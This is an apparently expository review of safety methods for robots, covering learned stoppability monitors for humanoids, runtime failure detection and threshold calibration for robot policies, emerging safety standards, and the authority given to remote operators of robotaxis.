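V(x) is the probability that a particular fallback controller can bring the robot from state x to a stop without a failure. Failures include falls, forbidden collisions and joints that move past their limits. A state counts as safe if V(x) is at least as high as a chosen threshold. Because V(x) depends on the controller, a better controller makes more states safe to stop from.

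Nobody can calculate V(x) exactly for a robot with 29 joints that keeps making and breaking contact with the floor, so Sun and colleagues estimate it with a method called PRISM. They first record states while a G1 takes an object from a conveyor cart, carries it to another area and releases it. For recordings on the physical robot, an augmented-reality headset shows a virtual workspace and a simulator checks for collisions, so the robot doesn't have to hit anything real.

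Next, they load each sampled state into the simulator and start the fallback controller from there. They label the state safe if the robot reaches the stable pose without falling or hitting anything, and unsafe if it falls or hits something. Doing this on hardware would damage the robot, and it would be slow because nobody can place a real robot directly into the middle of a stride.

They then train a neural network to predict the yes-or-no label from the state. A network trained on many such labels can learn to output something close to a probability. But the team gives safe and unsafe examples different weights to make up for their unequal numbers, which shifts the output, so it is safer to read it as a score rather than a probability.

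In the last step, the team looks for states where the network makes its largest errors, which tend to lie near the boundary between safe and unsafe. They record new runs of the task, sample the parts near such states more densely than the rest, simulate the stops and train the network again. They start with three runs and add three more in each round.

After 17 rounds and 7,339 simulated stops, the monitor recognised 87.9 percent of unsafe states and 94.3 percent of safe ones. A comparison monitor that used about as many stops, spread evenly across its runs, recognised 78.3 percent of unsafe states. Some of PRISM's advantage may come from more varied data, since it drew on 54 runs and the comparison on 30. When the team sampled all 54 runs evenly, the monitor recognised 89.2 percent of unsafe states but needed 12,564 stops. Compared with that approach, targeted sampling saved about 40 percent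 of the simulation work but recognised slightly fewer unsafe states.

### Misses and false alarms

The threshold decides how the monitor divides its errors between missed dangers and false alarms. Sun and colleagues tested several settings in simulation.

| Setting | Unsafe states caught | Safe states recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 99.4% | 62.1% |
| Middle | 94.1% | 93.6% |
| Lenient | 81.5% | 98.9% |

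At the strict setting, the monitor wrongly flags 38% of safe states. A run of the task has about 7,500 time steps, so the robot would hardly ever finish if every alarm stopped it. The middle setting is more practical but misses about one in 17 unsafe states.

These figures also depend on the floor. In a separate test, the monitor detected 88.8 percent of unsafe states under normal conditions but only 74.7 percent when the simulated floor had much more grip. Sun and colleagues explain that the feet usually slip a little during a stop, which takes away some of the robot's energy. On a high-grip floor the feet don't slip, so the robot brakes suddenly and tips over the edges of its feet. The monitor's training had not included this kind of fall. Changes in joint damping and motor response made hardly any difference, so a factory that wants to use such a monitor should first consider floor grip,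 including the effect of rubber mats and recent cleaning.

The team also tested the PRISM monitor on five new runs recorded on a physical G1. It caught 94.1 percent of unsafe states and recognised 70.0 percent of safe ones. A monitor trained on evenly sampled data from the same number of runs caught slightly fewer unsafe states (93.3 percent) but recognised more safe ones (77.3 percent). The recorded states are real, but the outcomes of the stops appear to come from the simulator, as they did in training. The test is therefore good evidence that the monitor can handle real sensor data, but much weaker evidence that the real robot would stop as predicted.

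Sun and colleagues describe failed stops as rare, yet when they sampled the task evenly, about 28 percent of the states were unsafe. In most of these failures, the robot's upper body hit something during the stop, while its legs stayed in place and it did not fall. These collisions happened mainly while the robot was picking up or placing the object. The fallback controller has no information about the conveyor, so it moves the arms to their standard pose even if something is in the way.

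A better fallback controller therefore looks more promising than a stricter threshold. If the robot first pulled its hand back from the cart and then raised its arms, many of the unsafe states might become safe. Sun and colleagues suggest a similar recovery policy for future work, which would return the robot to a stoppable state before the stop begins.

It would also ease a problem with using the monitor to trigger stops. The monitor starts the fallback controller when the predicted chance of success drops below the threshold, by which point the stop is less likely to work. Stopping then makes sense only if the threshold leaves a good margin or if carrying on would be worse. A robot that has to reach into a cart can't entirely avoid states where a stop is less likely to work.

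### Does 99 percent accuracy meet SIL 2?

Sun and colleagues say a monitor that catches over 99 percent of unsafe states meets the risk-reduction requirements of SIL 2. Safety integrity levels (SILs) grade safety functions, much as the performance levels of ISO 13849-1 do, and SIL 2 roughly matches performance level d. If the claim were right, a humanoid's stop could be nearly as reliable as factories expect of ordinary machines.

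The figure of 99 percent probably comes from IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. For a function that has to act no more than once a year, SIL 2 requires it to fail in fewer than one in 100 cases. A monitor that checks a walking robot many times a second falls under the requirement for frequent or continuous demands, which for SIL 2 is a probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFHD) below 10⁻⁶.

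If the robot entered one unsafe state an hour that only the monitor could catch, the monitor's 0.62 percent miss rate at the strict setting would give 6.2 × 10⁻³ misses per hour, over 6,000 times the SIL 2 limit. The monitor would stay within the limit only if the robot entered such a state less than once in 6,000 hours. In the PRISM data, more than a quarter of sampled states were unsafe.

The percentage is also the wrong measure because it is the share of simulated states that a network classified correctly on one task. It leaves out computer crashes, broken sensors and fallback controllers that fail after a correct prediction. On the high-grip floor, the monitor missed a quarter of the unsafe states even though none of its parts were faulty. A real SIL assessment also looks at how the system detects its own faults and how engineers developed and checked the software.

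A later paper by Ding and colleagues, which shares three authors with the PRISM study, is more cautious. It describes such a monitor as a way to reduce the remaining risk, but says that a data-driven prediction does not by itself provide a certifiable argument. This position fits the evidence better. PRISM could prevent some bad stops, but an engineer still couldn't use its accuracy in place of the missing failure rate.

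### Choosing between a stop and a controlled fall

PRISM doesn't specify what the robot should do if someone presses the button when it can't stop safely. It could delay the stop, but then software would be overruling a person in an emergency. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) proposes Safe-Stop, which gives the robot a second option. If a balanced stop looks feasible, a learned stop policy carries it out. Otherwise the robot switches to damping, in which the joints resist movement like shock absorbers, so it goes down with less force than if the motors went limp.

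Safe-Stop uses two estimators to make this choice. One learns from the outcomes of the stop policy, much as PRISM's monitor does. The other learns through a Hamilton–Jacobi backup, a control-theory technique that computes a state's value from the states that can follow it. A state is recoverable if the robot can reach a safe state from it without failing on the way. Safe-Stop attempts the balanced stop only if both estimators predict that it is feasible.

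Requiring both estimators to agree makes the robot less likely to attempt a hopeless stop. If each estimator wrongly approved 5 percent of hopeless stops and their errors were independent, both would approve only 0.25 percent of them. But if each also wrongly rejected 5 percent of feasible stops, the robot would fall in almost 10 percent of the cases where it could have stayed standing. The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, since an unfamiliar floor could mislead both estimators.

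A false alarm is therefore more serious in Safe-Stop than in PRISM, because it makes the robot fall when it could have stopped without falling, whereas in PRISM it interrupts the work. Such a fall may be acceptable on an empty floor but not next to a person. The G1 is about 1.3 metres tall, so if it falls towards the light curtain, it could reach up to 1.3 metres further than if it had stopped upright. A cell that relies on controlled falls needs that extra space, which the usual distance formula for a robot that stays upright does not include.

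Safe-Stop's advantage is that developers can use its estimators with different task policies without retraining, because the estimators don't depend on what the robot was doing before the stop. PRISM's monitor learned one task in one workspace, but that included where the conveyor was. A method built around the robot's own physical state may not detect that an arm is about to hit something.

Other researchers have tried to improve the fall itself. *SafeFall* (2025) uses reinforcement learning and a model of which parts break most easily to train full-size humanoids to limit damage when they fall. This lowers the owner's repair costs when a stop ends in a fall. For a person standing beside the robot, the direction of the fall and the force of the impact matter more, and a fall that spares an expensive head or hand could still injure that person's legs.

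### Lowering the robot before it has to stop

Agility's newest robot, Digit 5, can steer around people nearby, stop or sit down, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). In a promotional video, the robot drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear When You Come* (Tangermann, 2026) likens this to cowering. Agility's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, said the response depends on the kind of human presence the system detects.

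A robot that sits down has less far to fall and probably needs little or no active balancing, so a power cut does much less harm. Sitting replaces a safe state that depends on active control with one closer to the passive state that the standards assume. But the robot has to sit down early, while it is still balanced and the person is still some distance away.

Digit 5's ability to sit protects people only if the robot detects them, which it does with cameras and AI running on an Nvidia computer. The time it takes to sit also matters, because a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers more than three metres in two seconds. Claims Journal reports neither a detection rate nor a sitting time, but it notes that humanoids with legs are less predictable and a bigger safety risk near people than similar robots on wheels.

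Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites, but the earlier models worked behind barriers, so those hours provide little evidence about sharing a floor with people. Agility has a strong commercial reason to remove the barriers. Its chief business officer, Daniel Diez, argues that a warehouse can't put 150 robots to work if each one needs its own plexiglass enclosure.

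### A standard in preparation and a lawsuit

Manufacturers still have no finished safety standard for robots that balance. According to BSI's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes such robots, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves around, and the standard for service robots does not apply in factories. Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, said at a trade show that the humanoid industry lacked even a basic red button that stops a robot (Tech Briefs, 2025).

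A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to close the gap. It covers industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. By June 2026 it had reached the committee draft stage, when national experts comment on the text, according to ISO's *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the drafting, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would put publication around the middle of 2028.

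The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it won't cover a humanoid in a home or a shop. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction only an operator controls, so it wouldn't cover a fully teleoperated humanoid even in a factory. A second part will deal with how companies integrate these robots into a particular workplace, which for the Siemens cell would include where to put the light curtain.

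Until the standard is ready, outsiders have little evidence for judging a company's emergency stop. In November 2025 Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the American humanoid maker Figure, sued the company. He alleges that Figure dropped its work on certifying its robot's emergency stop and dismissed him after he raised safety concerns. Figure said it had dismissed him for poor performance and called his allegations false. Even if the allegation about certification is true, it would show only that the stop lacked a certificate, not how often it fails.

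China may introduce binding rules for humanoids. On 2 December 2026, its industry ministry announced a consultation on plans for mandatory national standards, including ones on mechanical and electrical safety, 周 and 张 (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*. The consultation runs from 3 to 9 December and covers proposals to write the standards, so manufacturers will have to wait for the technical requirements.

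## Detecting when the policy needs a stop or a human

Light curtains don't detect when a robot misses its grasp, picks up the wrong part or stalls. Either a person has to watch the robot all the time to notice these failures, or a runtime monitor has to detect them and call a person or trigger a stop.

### Constant watching or a call

The main drawback of constant watching is the labour it takes. *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system where several robots share operators, points out that full-time watching largely limits a company to one robot per operator. Watching 1,000 two-minute tasks takes more than 33 hours, and if one in fifty fails, operators spend nearly all of that time watching robots that need no help.

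A monitor saves most of this labour, at the price of missed, late and false alarms.

In its simplest form, a robot-gated rule needs one score and two thresholds. At each step the monitor computes a score r for how unfamiliar or risky the situation is, and then:

- calls a person when r rises above r_high
- hands control back when r falls below r_low, which is lower than r_high

With a single threshold, control would switch back and forth many times a minute when the score hovered around that value. If the thresholds are 0.7 and 0.4, a person takes over when the score rises to 0.7 and keeps control until it falls to 0.4, when the robot is clearly back in a situation it can handle.

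This kind of rule is older than vision-language-action models. Wan and colleagues describe how HG-DAgger, a method tested on autonomous driving, let drivers decide when to take over and used the states in which they did so to set a threshold on the policy's uncertainty. The trained policy could then flag similar states by itself. ThriftyDAgger had the robot request help in states that were unfamiliar or likely to end in failure, within a fixed limit on human interventions. Sirius-Fleet later applied this robot-gated approach to a deployed fleet and relaxed the thresholds as the policies improved.

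### What a monitor can measure

Many policies can generate several different actions for the same observation, and a monitor can measure how much those actions disagree. If eight samples all move the gripper left, the policy has one clear plan. If the samples differ widely, the policy may be failing, or there may be two good ways around an obstacle. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) reworded the instruction instead, and found that disagreement between a policy's responses to the different wordings was the only signal it compared that was informative from the first replanning step.

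A policy that issues actions in chunks offers another signal, because successive chunks overlap. If the policy predicts 16 actions and the robot carries out eight, the other eight cover the same moments as the start of the next chunk. Agia's detector, STAC, samples a batch of chunks each time, measures the statistical distance between the overlapping parts of successive batches and adds up the distances over the run. Because STAC compares batches, two equally good plans don't raise the score as long as both keep appearing. The score rises if the policy plans to go left and a moment later plans to go right. STAC misses confident errors, such as putting a cup in the wrong place, because the score stays low.

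A monitor can measure novelty as distance from the training data by comparing the policy's internal representation of the camera images with those from the demonstrations. Yu and colleagues match the whole run so far against the closest demonstration. They report nearly 95 percent accuracy on average over four real tasks, but only 80 percent in a separate comparison on hanging up a mug. This signal can cause false alarms because an unfamiliar scene doesn't always lead to failure. In one of Agia's simulated tests, robots managed to close boxes of unfamiliar sizes 41 percent of the time, but three monitors based on similarity to known images raised a false alarm in every successful run.

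A small network, called a probe, can also learn to predict failure from the policy's internal activity if it has examples of failed runs. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, trained a probe on the part of each failed run before the mistake, so that it would learn the signs of a coming failure. The probe takes about 0.1 milliseconds per step. On a real robot, it caught 48 percent of failures on familiar tasks and 26 percent on new ones by the time the failures began, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40 percent. No other monitor in the comparison caught more in either case, so early warning on new tasks is still weak.

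A vision-language model separate from the policy can judge whether the robot is making progress. Agia gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a video of the run so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, and had it answer "ok" or "failure". This can catch a confident mistake, in which the policy's actions stay consistent. The model needed the video, because it labelled every run a failure when given a single image. It took 14 seconds on average to answer. Newer models may be faster, but judging progress still requires watching the robot for a while.

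The monitor can also use a world model, a network that predicts what will happen if the robot carries out a given action, to look for failures before they happen. Sirius-Fleet uses this method to decide when to call someone. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) mentions a more recent system, Foresight, that uses a world model's internal states to detect failures in long tasks. If the prediction is right, this method could give a person more time than any of the other signals. But a world model trained without examples of wet cups slipping may wrongly predict that the robot will grasp one successfully.

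Published detection scores for all these signals can be too high, because failed runs usually last until the time limit. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found that the number of steps alone perfectly separated failed runs from successful ones. When they scored a monitor on only the early part of each run, the chance that it ranked a failed run above a successful one fell from 98 to 64 percent. A monitor on a working robot has to raise an alarm before the run ends, so only the early score is relevant.

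### How conformal calibration sets a threshold

Each of these signals gives a number, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it triggers an alarm. Conformal calibration sets this threshold using successful runs. Suppose engineers record 19 successful runs, note the highest score in each, and set the threshold at the highest of the 19. If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of ranking first and causing a false alarm.

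More generally, the engineers choose a false-alarm rate δ and set the threshold γ so that

P(the score exceeds γ at any point in a new successful run) ≤ δ

The method makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed, so it works with any of the signals. It does need enough runs to guarantee a low limit. With ten runs, even if the threshold is set at the highest score, the lowest limit it can guarantee on the chance of a new run exceeding it is 1 in 11, or about 9 percent.

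The guarantee covers only false alarms in successful runs, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. It also holds only on average over possible sets of calibration runs, so a robot with an unlucky set can exceed the false-alarm limit.

The more serious problem is that new runs must be exchangeable with the calibration runs, meaning that if the two sets were shuffled together, nobody could tell from the scores which were which. A new task, a cluttered table or different lighting can raise the scores of successful runs, and then the limit no longer holds. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) acknowledges this assumption and notes that researchers still routinely calibrate on known tasks and test on new ones, because nobody has data from the new tasks beforehand.

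Detectors can exceed their target false-alarm rate, especially on new tasks. Podolinsky and colleagues repeated their experiment 14 times with different training runs or held-out tasks. A standard conformal threshold met its false-alarm target in 57 to 71 percent of the repetitions on familiar tasks, and in at most 21 percent on new ones. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set thresholds on validation data for a 5 percent false-alarm rate and got about 7 percent from a simple progress monitor. They got 26.5 percent from a probe of the policy's internal activity, which they tested on new tasks. On real robots, Yu and colleagues found that a conformal detector raised many false alarms, probably because the robot's starting position varied so much.

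Engineers can reduce the problem by calibrating on a wider range of conditions. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added runs with distracting objects and reworded instructions to both the training and the calibration data. The added data improved detection in simulation and on a real arm, but they say it does not restore the formal guarantee when conditions change in other ways. They measured detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are real. For one policy on the real arm, the score rose from 0.41 to 0.54, which is still below the 0.73 that would result from flagging every run as a failure.

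Podolinsky and colleagues use a stricter procedure that limits both false alarms and late or missed detections, and returns no threshold if the data can't support the limits. It returned no threshold in four to seven of the 14 repetitions at false-alarm targets of 15 to 50 percent. When it did return one, false alarms on new tasks stayed within the target in 40 to 86 percent of cases. Getting no threshold is useful because engineers learn of the problem before the robot starts work.

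### A fast monitor and a slow one together

Agia's layered monitor, Sentinel, runs STAC and the vision-language model side by side and stops the robot if either raises an alarm. STAC is meant to detect erratic motion quickly, while the vision-language model is meant to detect when the robot moves steadily but makes no progress.

The simulated tasks were pushing a T-shaped block and using a pair of mobile arms to close a box or cover an object. The policies had learned from demonstrations, and the tests changed the size or position of the objects to cause failures. Each threshold was the 95th percentile of the scores from 50 successful runs under normal conditions.

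In the box-closing runs with erratic failures, STAC caught 99 percent of failures and raised false alarms in 6 percent of successful runs. The vision-language model caught 77 percent, with 9 percent false alarms. Together they caught every failure, but false alarms rose to 13 percent. Combining them helped more with slow failures, where STAC alone caught 44 percent and the two together caught 93 percent.

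In the real-world test, a mobile robot pushed a chair into place. The thresholds came from ten successful runs, and the test used ten failed and ten successful runs.

| Monitor | Failures caught (of 10) | False alarms (of 10 successes) | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among sampled actions | 6 | 1 | 10.7 s |
| STAC | 8 | 1 | 9.8 s |
| Vision-language model | 9 | 0 | 12.9 s |
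| STAC and vision-language model | 10 | 1 | 9.6 s |

Ten out of ten is a good result, but the sample is small. A monitor that caught only three failures in four would still catch all ten about once in 18 tries. The times are counted from the start of the run, so there is no measure of how long before any harm the alarm came. Agia states that the monitor detects failures as they occur and does not aim to predict them.

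Run length may also have helped STAC, because its score can only grow as a run continues. But run length can't fully explain the result, because STAC missed more than half of the slow failures. The layered design is still the most convincing part of the work, since a single signal would have missed many failures of one kind or the other.

### Betting against a safety certificate

A different kind of monitor starts from a claim that the robot will stay safe and looks for evidence against it. In Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, the claim is a barrier certificate, a function B that assigns a number to every state x of the robot and its surroundings. It has to meet three conditions:

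- B(x) is never negative
- B(x) is at least 1 outside the safe region
- on average, B(x) does not rise from one step to the next

If all three conditions hold, the probability that the robot ever leaves the safe region is at most B(x₀), the value of B at the robot's starting state. A neural network can learn such a function from data, but then nobody knows whether the third condition holds everywhere or whether it will still hold after a motor wears out.

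The monitor tests the third condition by placing imaginary bets that B will rise. It starts with a stake M of 1 and updates it at every step:

M(t+1) = M(t) × (1 + λ(t) × [B(x(t+1)) − B(x(t))])

The size of the bet, λ(t), depends only on what has already happened, and it grows when B has recently been rising. If B doesn't rise on average, no betting strategy can make the stake grow on average, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α at 0.1, a run where the certificate holds has at most a 10 percent chance of the stake reaching 10 and causing a false alarm. "Anytime-valid" means that this limit holds even though the monitor checks the stake at every step and can stop at any moment.

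The threshold needs no calibration runs, and a change in conditions doesn't undermine it the way it undermines a conformal threshold. If the change makes B rise on average, the alarm is correct because the certificate no longer holds. A correct alarm doesn't necessarily mean that the robot is heading for danger, and the robot can also drift towards danger without producing enough evidence to trigger an alarm.

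Cao and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated arm running π0.5, a vision-language-action model. The arm had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate or put a wine bottle on a rack, with ten starting positions for each task. The safe region was a box around the workspace. The team introduced six faults, one at a time. Three rotated the arm's horizontal movement commands by 90, 137 or 180 degrees, one combined the 90-degree rotation with a motor that ignored small commands, and two pushed the hand with a constant force of 10 or 25 newtons. This gave 180 runs with a fault, alongside 30 without one. An alarm triggered a protective stop, which set the motion command to zero and locked the joint brakes.

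Because missing an exit has serious consequences, the team made the monitor more sensitive early in the run. The alarm threshold started at a stake of about 3.7 and rose to 10 over the 300 steps (15 seconds). The lower starting threshold raises the theoretical limit on the false alarm rate from 10 to about 27 percent.

The stop reduced the number of faulty runs in which the arm left the safe region from 83 to 19, out of 180. None of the 30 fault-free runs triggered an alarm, but with so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 10 percent. When an alarm came before an exit, the median lead was 52 steps, or 2.6 seconds. With a threshold fixed at 10, the arm would have left the region in 40 runs.

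Most of the missed exits were fast. They occurred most often when the 25-newton force acted on the arm during the drawer task, and when the commands were 137 or 180 degrees off during the bowl task. In these runs the arm left the region within 35 to 39 steps, less than two seconds, before the stake had grown enough for the monitor to react. Any monitor that waits for evidence to accumulate has this limitation. A fixed limit on the arm's position or speed would be a sensible addition, because it can act on a single reading.

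The monitor also raised an alarm and stopped the arm in 137 faulty runs, and in at least 54 of them the arm would have stayed in the box anyway. These stops prevented few successes, because the faults had already caused most runs to fail. Only 12 faulty runs completed the task without the stop, and 10 did with it.

Applying the result to a real robot would take more work, because the certificate's inputs were 134 exact values from the simulator, including the position of every object, which a real robot would have to estimate from its cameras. The faults in the test were persistent errors in how the arm carried out commands, so the test gives good evidence about a damaged or disturbed arm but hardly any about a policy that picks up the wrong bottle without leaving the box.

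### What 67 calls do to an operator

Even a good monitor mostly raises false alarms if failures are rare. Take 1,000 tasks of which 2 percent fail, and a monitor that detects 90 percent of failures and raises a false alarm in 5 percent of successful tasks:

- 20 tasks fail, and the monitor reports 18 of them
- 980 tasks succeed, and the monitor raises a false alarm in 49 of them
- the operator gets 67 calls, of which 18 are real
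- 2 failures go unreported

The general formula, which Podolinsky and colleagues derive from Bayes' rule, is

share of calls that are real = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of tasks that fail, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Here it gives 27 percent.

An operator who finds nothing wrong in almost three out of four calls will reasonably come to expect false alarms. The operator may then answer more slowly or dismiss a call after a glance, even when the failure is real. The two unreported failures cause the opposite problem, because the operator relies on the monitor to call and nobody is watching when it misses a failure.

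Reducing false alarms would raise the share of calls that are real far more than catching more failures would. If the monitor caught all 20 failures, only 29 percent of its calls would be real. If it still caught 18 but raised false alarms in 1 percent of successful tasks, the share would rise to about 65 percent. In simulation, the layered system caught every failure but raised false alarms in 13 percent of successful tasks. A monitor with those rates would make about 147 calls, and one in seven would be real.

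When a policy improves and fails less often, a larger share of the monitor's calls are false alarms unless the monitor improves too. If only 0.5 percent of tasks failed, about one in 12 of the original monitor's calls would be correct. Engineers should therefore recalculate the share of correct calls whenever the policy changes, using the failure rate at their own site.

The monitor still saves a lot of work. At a minute each, 67 calls take little more than an hour, compared with 33 hours of watching. That saving probably justifies missing two failures if they only leave two boxes badly packed. If the missed failures could injure someone, the site needs other protection that doesn't depend on the monitor.

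### Which alarms should stop the robot

Whether a robot stops automatically or calls a person should depend mainly on how soon harm could occur. A person can help only if the alarm, the person's judgement, the command and the robot's stop all fit within that time. If an operator needed five seconds to understand the scene and respond, the barrier monitor's median lead of 2.6 seconds would be too short, so that alarm would have to stop the arm automatically. A robot that has been nudging a box against a shelf for half a minute can wait for a person to answer.

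The times in this table are rough, and each site would need to measure its own.

| What is going wrong | Time to harm | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A person enters the danger zone | Under about a second | Certified protective stop, with no learned monitor in between |
| The arm jerks or heads out of its workspace | A few seconds or less | Monitor triggers a protective stop, then calls a person |
| The robot is about to pour, cut or let go, and the monitor's score is high | Set by the next action | Robot pauses before the action and asks |
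| The robot has stalled or put an object in the wrong place | Tens of seconds or more | Monitor calls a person while the robot holds still |

When it is unknown how soon harm could occur, an arm on a fixed base should stop before asking a human for help, because a short pause is rarely a problem. A humanoid may be mid-stride, so its monitor also needs an estimate, such as PRISM's, of whether the robot can stop without falling.

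The type of failure could help in choosing between a stop, a retry and a handover. Podolinsky and colleagues trained their probe to predict which of ten types of failure is most likely, and suggest basing the choice on the riskiest of the three most likely types. For now this is a weak basis for a safety decision, because on a real robot with a new task, the probe's top prediction was only 8 percent more accurate than always predicting the most common failure.

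If a failure would waste only time, it may be better to ignore the alarm. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compared stopping and resetting a simulated robot at each alarm with letting every run finish. They assumed that a reset takes as long as ten typical successful runs. Stopping a doomed run early then saves at most about a quarter of the time needed for a reset, while a false alarm wastes a full reset and the interrupted attempt. With 11 to 14 percent of runs failing, even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would save time overall only if it raised false alarms in no more than 2.0 to 3.3 percent of successful runs. The real progress monitor raised them in 7 percent, and using it took more time than never intervening or using a plain timer that reset the robot after 168 steps.

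In a gentler response to the same alarms, the robot paused, let go if necessary and backed away before trying again. This cut the extra penalty by a factor of 3 to 13 but still didn't clearly beat leaving the robot alone, partly because of when the alarms came. In more than half of the failed runs where the comparison was possible, the alarm came after the last moment at which the policy still had an even chance of finishing the task by itself.

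These figures leave out injury and damage, and every failure in the simulation was a run that reached its time limit. They are a good reason not to reset a robot whenever a progress monitor raises an alarm, but they don't apply to an arm swinging towards someone. A site can accept many more false stops in that case, but not so many that staff start looking for ways to switch the monitor off.

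## Deciding what a remote operator may do

When a robot requests help, a remote operator can do only what the company's software permits, which may range from reading the robot's status to steering it. More authority lets the operator solve more problems, but it also lets a slow connection or a misread image do more harm.

### From watching to driving

The table lists five roles in order of authority. The tolerable delays are rough estimates based on what each role has to achieve. The limit for driving comes from research cited by Senator Markey's office, which suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous.

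| Role | Who controls motion | What the operator must see | Tolerable delay | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching | The robot | Position, status and alarms | Several seconds | The robot carries on unsupervised or parks |
| Answering a question | The robot | The object or scene in question, as it is now | Seconds, if the robot can wait safely | The robot keeps waiting, settles the question itself or goes to a minimal risk condition |
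| Suggesting a path | The robot, which checks the path first | The whole path and anything about to enter it | Seconds, if the robot checks again before moving | As above, and the robot discards the old suggestion |
| Commanding a stop | The robot brakes when the operator commands it | The hazard, and whether the stopping place is safe | Well under a second for a moving hazard | The robot has to stop by itself |
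| Driving | The operator | A live view all round, good enough to judge distances | Well under 300 milliseconds | The robot has to take back control and stop |

A remote operator who only watches does not affect how the robot moves. At Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, remote staff monitor the fleet, but Zoox told Markey that they get involved with a car only when it sends a request. Waymo's agents handle requests that range from checking whether a car is empty and clean to suggesting a way around an obstacle. The car's software resolves the vast majority of these requests before an agent answers, so a delay of a few seconds usually makes no difference.

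An operator who suggests a path has more influence. When a Motional car meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up area, it stops and sends its proposed plan to an agent. The agent can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes in a row to get past a blockage. May Mobility's agents can approve manoeuvres that go beyond a vehicle's pre-approved driving behaviour. The software still does all the steering in these cases, but a person has widened what it may do, so approving a bad manoeuvre can matter as much as steering the vehicle directly.

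The scene may also change after the operator looks at it, so the vehicle has to check the path again just before it moves. Waymo describes a car that waited to take a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. May Mobility's system blocks expired commands, a simple protection against late advice.

The mix of requests changes as the software improves. At Motional, unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 percent by early 2026. These are shares, so they don't show whether agents are less busy. But an agent's job can change a great deal in four years, and a role designed around static obstacles such as parked lorries may not suit the requests that remain.

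The letters contain little about remote stop commands. Motional's agents can direct a car to stop, for example near an emergency scene, but the automated system carries out the manoeuvre. This is sensible on a road, where braking hard in a fast lane may cause a crash. In a warehouse, where standing still is usually safe, a remote stop can act more directly. It is still only an extra, since it depends on a network and on somebody watching the right robot. If a site relies on a remote stop, the robot also has to stop when the link is lost, as the watchdog timer ensures in the humanoid cell.

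### Who may drive

Six of the seven companies that Markey questioned (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox) wrote that their remote staff don't drive the vehicles. Waymo has one tool close to remote driving, which lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move forward a short distance at 2 miles per hour, at fixed steering angles. The tool is for cars that have stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a high-speed road. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used it outside training.

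Tesla wrote in a letter that its remote operators may drive a car only as a last resort. They can take control when the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, although elsewhere in the letter Tesla wrote that direct control starts only from a standstill. The car then limits its speed to 10 miles per hour. The system also limits acceleration and checks the connection and the car's condition before it accepts commands. Without taking direct control, operators can nudge the car forwards or backwards, change its destination or restart its systems.

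Tesla allows this so that a car stuck in a bad position can move at once, without waiting for a police officer or a Tesla employee to get in and drive it away. That reason has become stronger since 3 September 2026, when Tesla began commercial service with the Cybercab, a robotaxi without a permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, according to *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. An officer can't simply get in and drive a stranded Cybercab to the kerb.

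For companies whose remote staff only advise, a broken link is mostly an inconvenience, because most of these companies have vehicles that can stop or pull over without help. Markey's office argues that this behaviour shows how much the vehicles rely on remote staff. It does show that the service relies on them, but a car that can park itself safely after losing contact depends on them much less than one that can't, provided it can do so in the situation that prompted the call.

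A link that fails while someone is driving remotely is more serious, because the car loses its driver while it is moving. Tesla's letter describes checks on the connection before the car accepts commands, but not what the car does if the connection fails afterwards. Anyone who allows remote driving should specify and test that response, including a time limit and a fallback controller that stops the vehicle.

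### The reported delays

The delays below come from the companies' letters and their later correspondence with Markey's office. A dash means neither the letters nor the office's report gives a figure.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | – |
| Waymo, Philippines | 250 ms | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional, vehicle to operator | 300 ms | – |
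| Motional, operator to vehicle | 80 ms | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora | – | – |
| Tesla | – | – |

The most important omission is the seconds the agent needs to look at the scene and respond. Waymo counts only the time a message takes to travel between the car and the agent. If an answer takes five seconds in all, the messages take up at most half a second of that.

This weakens one of the objections Markey's office makes to Waymo's centres in the Philippines. Their one-way delay is two-thirds longer than the US centres', but that adds only 0.2 seconds to a question and its answer. The agents' training and attention almost certainly matter more for remote assistance. The extra delay would matter if the agents were driving, because a car at 10 miles per hour travels 90 centimetres in 0.2 seconds.

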